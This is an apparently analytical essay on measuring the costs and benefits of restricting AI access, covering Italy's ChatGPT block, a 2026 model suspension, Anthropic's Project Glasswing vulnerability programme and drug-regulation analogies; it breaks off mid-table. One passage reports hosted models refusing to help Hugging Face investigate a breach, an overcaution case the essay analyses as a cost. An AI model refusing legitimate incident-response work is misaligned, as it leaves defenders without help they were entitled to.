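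Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, objected that four days is too short to judge software work, which goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after it. They measured the combined number of saved changes to code ("commits"), proposed changes to projects and new projects. Commits make up about 90% of the total. During the block, Italian developers did 6.4% less than the comparison group's trend would predict, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 10%. Bonabi and colleagues therefore say that access raises productivity by 6.4%. The loss was 15.2% among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts and was not significant for more experienced developers.

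The productivity estimate uses about 299,000 weekly observations, roughly a fifth of the 1.4 million that the headline sample of 88,022 people would supply over 16 weeks. Activity was 7.9% lower in the first week of the block, 2.9% lower in the second, 0.7% lower in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth. The figures for the second and third weeks could easily be due to chance.

Bonabi and colleagues also report that access increased "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. This claim is weaker because the 9.6% compares the weeks after the block with the weeks before it, and developers had ChatGPT in both periods. During the block, knowledge sharing did not fall significantly.

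### Why the three results differ

| Users | Periods compared | What counts as output | Overall result | Newer accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,200 | 2 days before, 2 days after | Days with a release | −50%, only for users with an organisation | No significant change |
| About 36,000 | 4 days before, 4 days after | Days with any productive work | +3%, not significant | +8% |
| 88,022 | 8 weeks before, 4 weeks during | Number of commits, proposals and new projects | −6.4% | −15.2% |

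The 50% figure is a poor estimate of what a country loses when it blocks a chatbot. It is based on two days of data on a rare event in a subgroup, and its creators no longer use it.

The overall results of the two larger studies are closer than they look. The second study's estimate of +3% has a 95% interval of about −4% to +9%. Bonabi and colleagues' interval for the first week of the block, which covers nearly the same days, is about −14% to −1%. The intervals overlap, so a loss of 2 or 3% would fit both, if a block affects days of work and amounts of work similarly.

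The number of days a person is active and the number of commits they make may not move together. Suppose a novice usually works two days a week and makes five commits each day, but during the block works three days a week and makes three commits each day. Active days rise by half, but commits fall from ten to nine. The same change could therefore count as a gain in one study and a loss in the other. This probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted the amount of activity and got broadly similar results.

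The two studies also define "less experienced" differently. An account from 2017 could be six years old in 2023, and the newer half of Kreitmeir and Raschky's sample includes many professionals whom Bonabi and colleagues would not call novices. The gain that Kreitmeir and Raschky found peaked two days after the block and then shrank, so novices may have gained for a few days and lost more over the month. The longer study has better evidence on the whole month, since Italian developers had followed the same trend as the others for eight weeks before the block. It is still unclear whether novices gained or lost in the first days.

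Researchers also disagree about what people could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that neither had reached Europe, and Bertomeu and colleagues agree about Bard. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool. To see whether it reduced the loss, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. The loss was 5.2% in the fully supported languages and 8.5% in the others. They conclude that few people switched to Copilot, but switching would produce a difference in this direction, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

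To check whether VPNs had distorted the result, they also looked at the first week alone, assuming that few people had yet found a way around the block. But in Kreitmeir and Raschky's search data, interest in VPNs was highest on the first working day, which suggests otherwise. If many Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, all three studies underestimate its value to them.

None of the three studies had data on who used ChatGPT, so each averages over users and non-users. If, hypothetically, a quarter of Italian developers relied on it and the block did not affect the others, an average loss of 6.4% would mean a loss of about 26% for those who did. Without the real share, the studies can estimate the effect of a national block on developers in general, but not the loss to those who depend on the tool.

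### What investors expected

Bertomeu and colleagues used stock prices to study the same four weeks. They ranked Italian firms by how many of their employees' tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up, and matched them with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the block, the more exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer firms lost more. The loss was 6.8% when the researchers ranked firms by how often investors searched for AI topics, and 8.7% when they ranked them by how often managers mentioned AI in calls with investors.

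The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. This is compatible with the 9% because that figure is the difference between two groups of firms. Exposed firms could have fallen by 4.5% while the others rose by 4.5%. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have protected large, established companies from smaller rivals that ChatGPT was helping to catch up. In that case, part of the 9% moved from one set of shareholders to another, and counting all of it as a loss would overstate the total harm.

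The figure is also far too large to be the cost of four weeks without a chatbot. A firm that earned nothing for four weeks would lose about 8% of a year's profit. If its shares trade at 15 times annual profit, that loss is about 0.5% of its value. Most of the 9% must reflect something else, such as fear that Italy would restrict AI again, or other news that hit the same firms. The prices of exposed firms did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, which fits lasting worry about regulation better than a temporary loss of output.

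The same study makes a cleaner comparison between financial analysts in Italy and abroad who forecast the earnings of the same Italian companies. During the block, the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, so changes at the company cannot explain the gap. In a later version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy had used AI less during the block. The GitHub studies have no such evidence that people stopped using the tool. Detectors make mistakes, but those mistakes could produce this result only if they changed in Italy at the time of the block.

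Other researchers have used the block to study quite different outcomes. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, for example, Gu and Spann (2025) examine how many reviews consumers write.

### Losing Fable 5 but keeping Opus 4.8

The June 2026 suspension left no unaffected country for comparison, so Hua compared 297 developers who had started using Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Anthropic's coding tool can label a proposed code change with the model used, and Hua used these labels to sort public proposals on GitHub by model. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of the first group's labelled proposals before the suspension, under 1% during it, and 27% in the two weeks after access returned.

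Hua measured whether each proposal was merged (made part of the project) within seven days. Relative to the comparison group, the share merged was 1.4 percentage points higher in the two periods with Fable 5 than during the suspension (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers used Fable 5 for only some of their work even when they had it, so Hua also estimated the effect per proposal that used it, which was 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

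Losing a model and then getting it back is a stronger test of the effect of access than only losing it. An unrelated event could produce the same pattern only if it affected Fable 5 users differently from other users, began around 12 June and ended around 1 July. The return is difficult to interpret, however, because Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, Americans had a holiday on 4 July, and subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July.

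Hua's placebo test compares the two weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension. Nobody in the study had the model in either period, so the difference should be near zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. This could easily be chance, but it is larger than the estimated effect of Fable 5, so the study has little power to detect a benefit of one or two points.

The merge rate also had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, the developers who later adopted it already had 92.7% of all their proposals merged within a week. During the suspension the figure was 91.8%, so a better model could have helped with only the remaining 8.2%. A gain of 1.4 points would be about a sixth of that remainder. The upper limit of 4.3 points would mean that Fable 5 cut the share of proposals not merged within a week by about half, though 4.3 points may look like almost no difference.

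Hua therefore also looked at merging within one hour, which starts at about 75% and so can rise or fall. The estimated change was zero, with an interval of 5.8 points on each side. Five ordinary model upgrades in 2026 allowed a more precise estimate. Among developers who switched to the newer model, the seven-day merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Because these developers chose when to switch, other causes are harder to rule out than in the suspension study, but there is no sign of a large gain that the suspension study missed.

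Self-merging is a bigger problem for interpretation. In a sample of 2,019 proposals, developers had merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical proposal waited less than half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer considered the work finished, and a developer who accepts nearly everything will accept both good and mediocre code. Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if better models help mostly when someone else reviews the code. Developers later reversed only 0.3% of merged proposals with either model, too few to reveal a difference in quality.

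Hua also could not measure the amount of work reliably. The Fable 5 users opened 4.8 proposals a day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension. A sample of the comparison group fell from 6.5 to 4.1 over the same time, apparently because of how Hua had selected the group. Neither group had Fable 5 in either period, yet their trends were clearly not parallel, so Hua did not use the comparison to estimate an effect.

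Labelled proposals are also scarce. Only about 1% of merged proposals made with Anthropic's tool name the model, and of the 253 Fable 5 users who were active during the suspension, only 84 opened a proposal that credited Claude. When Hua used every proposal from these developers, with or without a label, the estimate was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). Giving each developer equal weight raised it to 3.6 (+0.1 to +7.1), the only significant result among the many checks. The first estimate is for the average proposal, so it depends heavily on the busiest developers. The second is for the typical developer, who may have gained more.

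Most of these developers kept using AI in June. During the suspension, 75% of their labelled proposals named Opus 4.8, which solves 69% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a common coding test, compared with 80% for Fable 5. Hua's study therefore estimates what people lose when they have to use the second-best model. This is the relevant comparison for a government that is thinking of suspending only the newest model, at least for everyday coding. One can infer little from it about the effects of a country blocking AI altogether, and nothing about the effects on the security teams that lost Mythos 5, for whom Opus 4.8 may have been a much poorer substitute.

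The switch may also have had a spillover effect. If thousands of people moved to Opus 4.8 at once, it could have become slower for those already using it, including the comparison group. Hua notes that a slowdown shared by both groups drops out of the calculation. This keeps the slowdown from distorting the estimate of what Fable 5 does for its users, but it leaves out part of the harm from the suspension. Suppose that 1,000 people lose a model and move to another that 10,000 people already use. Each of the 1,000 finishes four fewer tasks, three because the substitute is weaker and one because it is now slow. Each of the 10,000 finishes one fewer. Difference-in-differences gives a loss of three tasks for each person who lost the model, or 3,000 in all, while the real loss is 14,000. Nobody has shown that Opus 4.8 did slow down, but a study of this design would not detect it if it had.

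### What the comparisons leave out

None of these studies estimates the harm that a restriction prevented. For Italy, that harm was a loss of privacy, which GitHub activity and share prices don't measure. The block probably also had a lasting benefit, since OpenAI introduced age checks and an objection procedure to get the service restored. The right to object applied to users across Europe, so a comparison of privacy in Italy and France would miss much of the gain.

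The same difficulty is worse for misuse. A fraudster in Milan can target someone in Lyon, so a block in Italy could also reduce losses in the French comparison group. Four weeks is too short a period to observe rare attacks. People determined to misuse AI may also have been among the first to install a VPN.

The record of benefits is also incomplete. Public GitHub projects don't include code that companies keep private, and Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks. Company staff may therefore have lost more than the volunteers and freelancers who could get around the block at home. Teachers, translators and doctors left no comparable public record of their work.

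The effects of a short block can also differ from those of a long one. If developers had only postponed their work, activity in the four weeks after Italy's block should have risen about 6.4% above normal to make up for the loss. Bonabi and colleagues found it 0.7% below normal, with an upper limit of about 4.5% above, so developers did not fully catch up in that time. Under a permanent block, the monthly loss might have shrunk as people found other tools and firms changed their methods, or grown as the rest of the world got better models. Effects on what people learn take even longer to appear.

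Companies lost more in the June 2026 suspension because it took them by surprise. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), they had planned for interruptions caused by a supplier's failure, but not for a government order withdrawing a model. Firms that have since arranged a second supplier would lose less in another suspension, so the June 2026 losses may overstate what a repeat would cost.

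### Lotteries and stepwise rollouts

A developer or government could learn more by planning the comparison in advance. If a company can admit only some applicants at first, it can choose them by lottery and compare them with those still on the waiting list. Because access is assigned at random, as in a drug trial, researchers don't have to assume parallel trends. Everyone eventually gets in, which makes the lottery easier to defend, but the comparison ends once the waiting group has access, so a three-month waiting list can only show what people do with three months of access.

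A stepwise rollout does the same with organisations or regions. Twelve regions might join over six months, two each month in random order. In every month before the last, some regions have access and others don't, so researchers can separate the model's effect from that of a holiday or a rival's launch. They can also compare each region's results before and after it joins. If a hospital in one region fixes a flaw that also threatened its neighbours, the regional total includes the benefit to them.

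To measure spillovers directly, a company could give access to a random half of the applicants in some regions and to none in others. It could then compare the applicants without access in the first regions with those in the second. Neither group has the model, so any lasting difference between them comes from living or working near people who do.

Experiments of this kind have their own weaknesses. Hua points out that participants know that someone is watching them, and that they often ignore the tool they receive. In one large field experiment, only 44% of the developers who were offered an AI coding tool at one company had adopted it after 29 weeks. If the tool helps only those who use it, the average effect of the offer is then 44% of the effect of use. The required sample grows with the square of that dilution:

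1 / 0.44² ≈ 5.2,

so the trial needs about five times as many people. Collecting more data on each person is a poor remedy, because one person's results resemble one another. In Hua's data the correlation between merge outcomes for the same developer is 0.42. In a trial that compares different people, 20 proposals from one developer would carry about as much information as two from unrelated developers.

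Rare harms make far greater demands. Suppose that in a year, one person in 100,000 without the model causes a serious harm of some kind, and that access doubles this to two. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two probabilities. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% standard of significance and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With p₁ = 0.00001 and p₂ = 0.00002, n is about 2.35 million people per group, or 4.7 million in total. Researchers would still expect only about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. If only one in five people with access used the model, and the risk doubled only for them, each group would need about 43 million people.

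In an experiment, researchers would also have to trace each harm to a participant, and they could not assign unsolved crimes to either group. A company could not responsibly measure the harm by giving a dangerous capability to millions of strangers, and if it admitted only vetted applicants, it would be studying the people least likely to cause harm.

A company could more easily count an earlier step, such as serious attempts to get help with an attack. If one user in 1,000 makes such an attempt and a new function doubles the rate, a trial with about 23,500 people per group could detect the increase. A large hosted service could run it within its normal operations, with its safeguards in place. Researchers would still have to estimate the later steps, from attempt to damage.

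## Giving defenders access first: the case of Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic gave some defenders a powerful model well before others, which resembles a stepwise rollout. But it chose organisations for their importance rather than by lottery, so those that had to wait are a poor comparison group. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, and let about 50 partners use the model to look for flaws in their own software. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. This defender-first release was meant to get important software repaired before attackers had a comparable tool.

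### From suspected flaws to patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It did not say how many they had fixed. It gave more detail about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results for flaws of high or critical severity ("serious" flaws, for short):

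| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated as serious | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessors confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 |

The rows are not strict subsets. Some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for an assessment, so the 530 includes flaws that only the model had rated.

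Anthropic applied the 62% confirmation rate to all 6,202 flaws and projected nearly 3,900 serious ones. This projection is too high if the assessors started with the most convincing cases. Severity ratings also depend on who makes them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

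Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws disclosed to them, but an early count like this understates how many they will eventually patch. Suppose a programme sends ten reports a day and maintainers fix every flaw after exactly 60 days. By day 75 the programme has sent 750 reports, and maintainers have fixed the 150 that are at least 60 days old. Only 20% are patched at that point, although all of them will be eventually. Anthropic's policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and in May much of that time remained. Anthropic also said it had probably missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it acknowledged that many maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

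By November, the age of the reports explained much less of the low share of flaws patched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the May totals for flaws of every severity, with 1,596 disclosed and 97 patched. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 5,087 disclosed and 629 patched, so the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that early batch. This upper limit is approximate, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals and may still be missing some patches. Still, most of the early reports had apparently not led to a fix after more than five months, well past the 90 days.

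Critics use a lower figure. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026) reported the same number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic holds back details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. Garrity, who writes these analyses for VulnCheck, had found a similar mismatch in September and could not reconcile the numbers.

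The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Security firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they had reviewed by November, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. And Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. In October it launched a service that sends unchecked reports to projects that opt in. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from this service by November. According to VulnCheck, the developers judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 had low severity, and had yet to assess the other 9.

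### Why a flaw found is not an attack prevented

Attackers never use most of the flaws that other people discover. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities published in those six months. By November VulnCheck had linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found attacks using two. These rates may be low because attackers had little use for the flaws, in which case fixing them prevented little harm, or because the fixes arrived before attackers could use them.

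The harm averted by fixing a flaw is roughly

P × D × s,

where P is the probability that attackers would otherwise have exploited it before someone else fixed it, D is the damage they would have done, and s is the share of that damage that the fix prevents. The last term is below 1 because many users install updates late or never. Suppose that P is 1%, D is $5 million and s is 60%. A programme that finds 1,000 flaws and gets all of them fixed averts $30 million of harm. Another that finds 10,000 but gets only 300 fixed averts $9 million, although its headline number is ten times as large.

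An average value for D can also mislead. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Fixing that one flaw may have prevented more harm than fixing hundreds of minor ones. A fix can cause harm if attackers use it to build an exploit before users install it, which GLM-5.3 made possible for Firefox.

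Even a perfect estimate for every patch would measure the value of scanning software with Mythos Preview, not the value of restricting access to the model. The same partners could have scanned the same software if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. The benefit of the restriction is limited to protection that was in place before attackers had a comparable tool but would have come too late if they had received the model in April.

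### The chance of a useful head start

Commey's model gives the probability that selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Defenders complete deployment at rate μ, taking 1/μ years on average, and the private window lasts τ years. As before, adversaries find a substitute at rate λS.

The probability density for deployment at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

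μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

In an example from Commey, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries take three months (λS = 4), and the window lasts a year (τ = 1). The chance of a useful head start is then

0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.111 × 0.989 ≈ 0.11,

or 11%. The table compares this with other cases. The fourth row uses Commey's baseline values, and the last two are rough guesses for Glasswing.

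| Average time to deploy | Average time to a substitute | Window | Chance of a useful head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 3 months | No end | 11% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 1 year | 20% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 1.72 years | 72% |
| 2 months | 4 months | 63 days | 53% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 63 days | 23% |

When adversaries are quick, extending the window barely helps, because they will probably have a substitute before the extra time begins. Halving the time defenders need almost doubles their chance of success.

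The Glasswing rows use two time periods. The first is the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Claude Fable 5. The second is the lag of about four months before the open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in building browser exploits. Fable 5 sent most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so its release arguably did not end the window. If the window has no end date, the chances rise to 67% and 40%.

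The time to deploy is the least certain input. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But that average covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases. It also excludes the wait for an assessment before patching and the time users take to install the update. If deployment took two weeks, the chance of a head start would be about 89% even with the 63-day limit.

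The developer's interests also affect the length of the window. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), another mathematical model of staged release, a laboratory weighs what it loses by waiting against the benefit to defenders, and may therefore choose too short a window. Commey describes the opposite risk, that a laboratory earning money from controlled access may restrict a model for longer than is good for society. For Anthropic, an early general release would have brought in customers, while exclusivity brought publicity and close ties with large companies. It is hard to tell from outside which incentive was stronger.

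### Three worlds that did not happen

Whether Glasswing looks like a success depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done with the model. It could have kept Mythos Preview to itself, released it to everyone in April, or run a larger programme from the start.

If nobody outside Anthropic had used the model, partners would have kept searching with weaker ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that over 90% of the 271 would have remained in the browser without the new model. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time or learned from the first attempt. Running both models on the same version of the code with the same budget would be a fairer test. Glasswing looks better than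 giving nobody outside Anthropic access, unless access leaked or attackers learned a lot from the patches, because attackers otherwise gained nothing from a programme that excluded them.

A general release in April would have given the model to attackers and every other defender at the same time. Researchers have not observed anything close to this. The nearest later event was the arrival of GLM-5.3 in August. A rise in attacks after then would suggest that an April release would have caused harm sooner. But defenders had spent four months patching by August, so the same capability might have done more damage in April.

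Anthropic partly created the larger programme eight weeks later. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, including providers of power, water and healthcare, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools eventually. How much an earlier expansion would have achieved depends on who can repair what the model finds. Businesses using a related Anthropic product with the weaker Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to their control of their own code. More scanning would mainly have added to the backlog of volunteers who were already asking for fewer reports.

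A larger programme is also more likely to give an attacker a way in. If each member independently has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its access (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200, and almost certain with 10,000. Anthropic could cut off a stolen account once it noticed the misuse, so a leak of this kind would do less damage than the theft of the model's weights.

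### Evidence that could separate them

The most useful missing figures are how long partners and non-partners took to patch flaws before and after April. The organisations that joined in June would be a better comparison group than firms in general, because Anthropic considered them important enough to admit. If the original partners became faster at fixing flaws in April and May and the later group did not, early access probably helped. This comparison would still not measure effects on companies outside the programme.

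Public totals aren't enough to make this comparison. Epoch AI (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large technology organisations. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was announced was about 490, and the count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. But Mythos Preview was not the only possible cause of the rise. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* describes Daybreak, a programme for defenders that OpenAI launched in May, and Epoch AI notes that more people may have been looking for bugs. Splitting the 21 organisations by when they got access to Mythos Preview would help to separate these causes.

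Researchers could also follow individual flaws. They would need to know whether attackers had used each flaw before the patch, or afterwards against people who had not updated, and whether another defender had found it independently. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people would soon have found most of the flaws, withholding the model from everyone would have done less harm than the Glasswing totals suggest.

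Anthropic could run an experiment to measure the value of faster reporting. It has more confirmed flaws than it can report at once, so it could randomize the order in which it reports flaws of similar severity and compare how often attackers exploit those reported early and late. With 5,000 flaws and an exploitation rate of 1.3%, researchers would expect about 65 exploited flaws, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. The experiment could not show what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April, which the case against a general release depends on.

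### The dispute over delay

Anthropic based its case for delay on the state of its safeguards. In May it said that releasing such a model without adequate safeguards would soon make it much cheaper for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Starting with partners whose code runs on millions of machines makes sense because their fixes could protect many other people, provided the head start is long enough. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came close on the exploit test after about two months, which suggests that defenders had less time than Anthropic had assumed, at least for that kind of attack.

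The security researcher Bruce Schneier objected that outsiders had to take the results on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that something about the data looked wrong. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw that it has reported or plans to report in open-source code. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This makes it hard to invent a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the flaw mattered. The fingerprints also cover only open-source projects, so outsiders must still rely entirely on trust for the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own software.

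Schneier also wrote that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, which is hard to establish without the data he says are missing. AISI's simulated attacks suggest that Mythos Preview was better than other models at attacking networks, which is a different task from finding bugs in source code.

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that wide access favours defenders because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Attackers already have open-weight models, and are unlikely to rely on a hosted service where a company can watch and block them. Saxe therefore wants developers to offer their best cybersecurity functions widely through monitored services. If Saxe is right about attackers, a hosted general release in April would have added little harm,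 and the restriction mainly delayed other defenders' access.

The argument depends on defenders using their access to protect systems. The November figures are evidence against this for open-source software, whose maintainers could not keep up with the reports they already had. IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who doubts that organisations with few resources will gain much, and notes that infrastructure providers find patching especially difficult. Saxe also says that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, often through basic weaknesses such as exposed administration pages and outdated software. If so, fixing previously unknown flaws prevents less harm than either side tends to assume, because the attackers have other ways in.

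Anthropic has since moved some way towards Saxe's position. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes wider defensive access to the successor model and a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. But the credits pay for the use of Claude, and the scarcest resource so far has been maintainers' time.

### A cost with a known victim

Restrictions built into a model can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated its July breach, hosted models refused to help, and its staff had to switch to an open-weight one. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused, while Commey writes that Hugging Face did not identify the providers.

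The harm from the refusals would be any extra damage that the attackers did, or could have done, while the investigators looked for another tool, but nobody has published how long that took. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work that hosted services reject. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a provider lifts some limits for identified incident responders and logs what they do. Either measure would reduce the harm without giving every user the same freedom.

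### Benefits that nobody misses

When a model refused its request during an emergency, Hugging Face knew what it had lost, but most people who lose a benefit because access is restricted never find out. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped one bank in Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. If a bank outside the programme lost the same amount, its managers would blame the fraudster. They could not know whether the model would have caught the fraud, and no public record would attribute the loss to restricted access. The victim of an attack carried out with a released model is much easier to identify, at least if investigators find out which tool the attacker used. An official or company that fears blame therefore has a reason to restrict access too much.

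The classic attempt to count such losses concerns medicines. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, the US Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that a new medicine worked, as well as that it was safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, which used the pattern of earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He predicted about 40 a year, while the actual number was about 16. He found little sign that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, and concluded that its net cost to patients was comparable to a 5 to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

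Peltzman could not name any patient who had suffered because a drug was never sold. Critics attacked the prediction on which his result depended. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. A simple count also gives a minor variant of an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough, so a 60% fall in new drugs need not mean a 60% fall in their benefits.

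Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried a different baseline in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the same requirements. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, regulation accounts for about a twofold fall rather than the full sixfold. But Britain also became more cautious after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

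## How the horizon can change the sign

Some of the medicines that the 1962 law kept off the American market might have helped patients for decades, so the law's estimated harm depends on how many years an analyst counts. The estimated effect of restricting access to AI also depends on the number of years counted, and a longer count can change the size of the net effect or turn a gain into a loss.

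### A total that crosses zero twice

Let N(T) be the cumulative net effect of a restriction up to the horizon T, meaning all the harm it has averted by then minus everything it has cost. If C is the one-off cost of setting it up, a(t) the harm averted per month at time t, and b(t) the benefits lost per month, then

N(T) = −C + ∫₀ᵀ [a(t) − b(t)] dt.

Suppose that a restriction costs 20 units to set up and prevents 10 units of harm a month. (These numbers are invented.) After six months attackers get an equally good substitute, so the restriction no longer prevents any harm. Honest users lose 3 units of benefit a month throughout, perhaps because their employers forbid the substitute.

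For the first six months the total rises by 7 units a month. It starts at −20, passes zero at 20/7 ≈ 2.9 months and reaches +22 at month 6. After that it falls by 3 units a month and passes zero again at

6 + 22/3 ≈ 13.3 months.

Analysts who report at different times can disagree about the sign without any of them making a mistake. One who reports after two months finds a net loss of 6 units, one who reports after six months finds a gain of 22, and one who reports after two years finds a loss of 32.

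Now suppose people used the six months to prepare, for instance by replacing old systems, and that this work prevents p units of harm a month from month 6 on. If p is below 3, the second crossing moves to month 6 + 22/(3 − p).

| Harm averted by preparation, per month | Total at month 12 | Total at month 24 | Second crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −32 | Month 13 |
| 1 | +10 | −14 | Month 17 |
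| 2 | +16 | +4 | Month 28 |
| 2.5 | +19 | +13 | Month 50 |
| 4 | +28 | +40 | Never |

In the long run, the sign depends on whether p is above or below 3, but p is the hardest term to measure. The set-up cost appears in a budget, and researchers can estimate lost benefits from events like Italy's block on ChatGPT. But p consists of attacks prevented, possibly years later, by work that people would not have done without the delay.

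The total falls after month 6 only because the restriction stays in force. If officials lifted it when the substitute arrived, users would get their 3 units a month back and the total would stay at +22, unless the restriction had a lasting effect. Even a lasting loss of half a unit a month would bring the total to zero by month 50.

### Better practice, worse exams

Restricting pupils' access can produce the opposite pattern, with the loss first and the gain later. A pupil without a chatbot does worse on today's exercises but may learn more from doing them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in a field experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025).

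Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey took part in the autumn of 2023. The school had already assigned them to about fifty classes at random, and the researchers divided the classes into three groups. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

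The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. One had textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes. The table shows average scores out of 1, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences.

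| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
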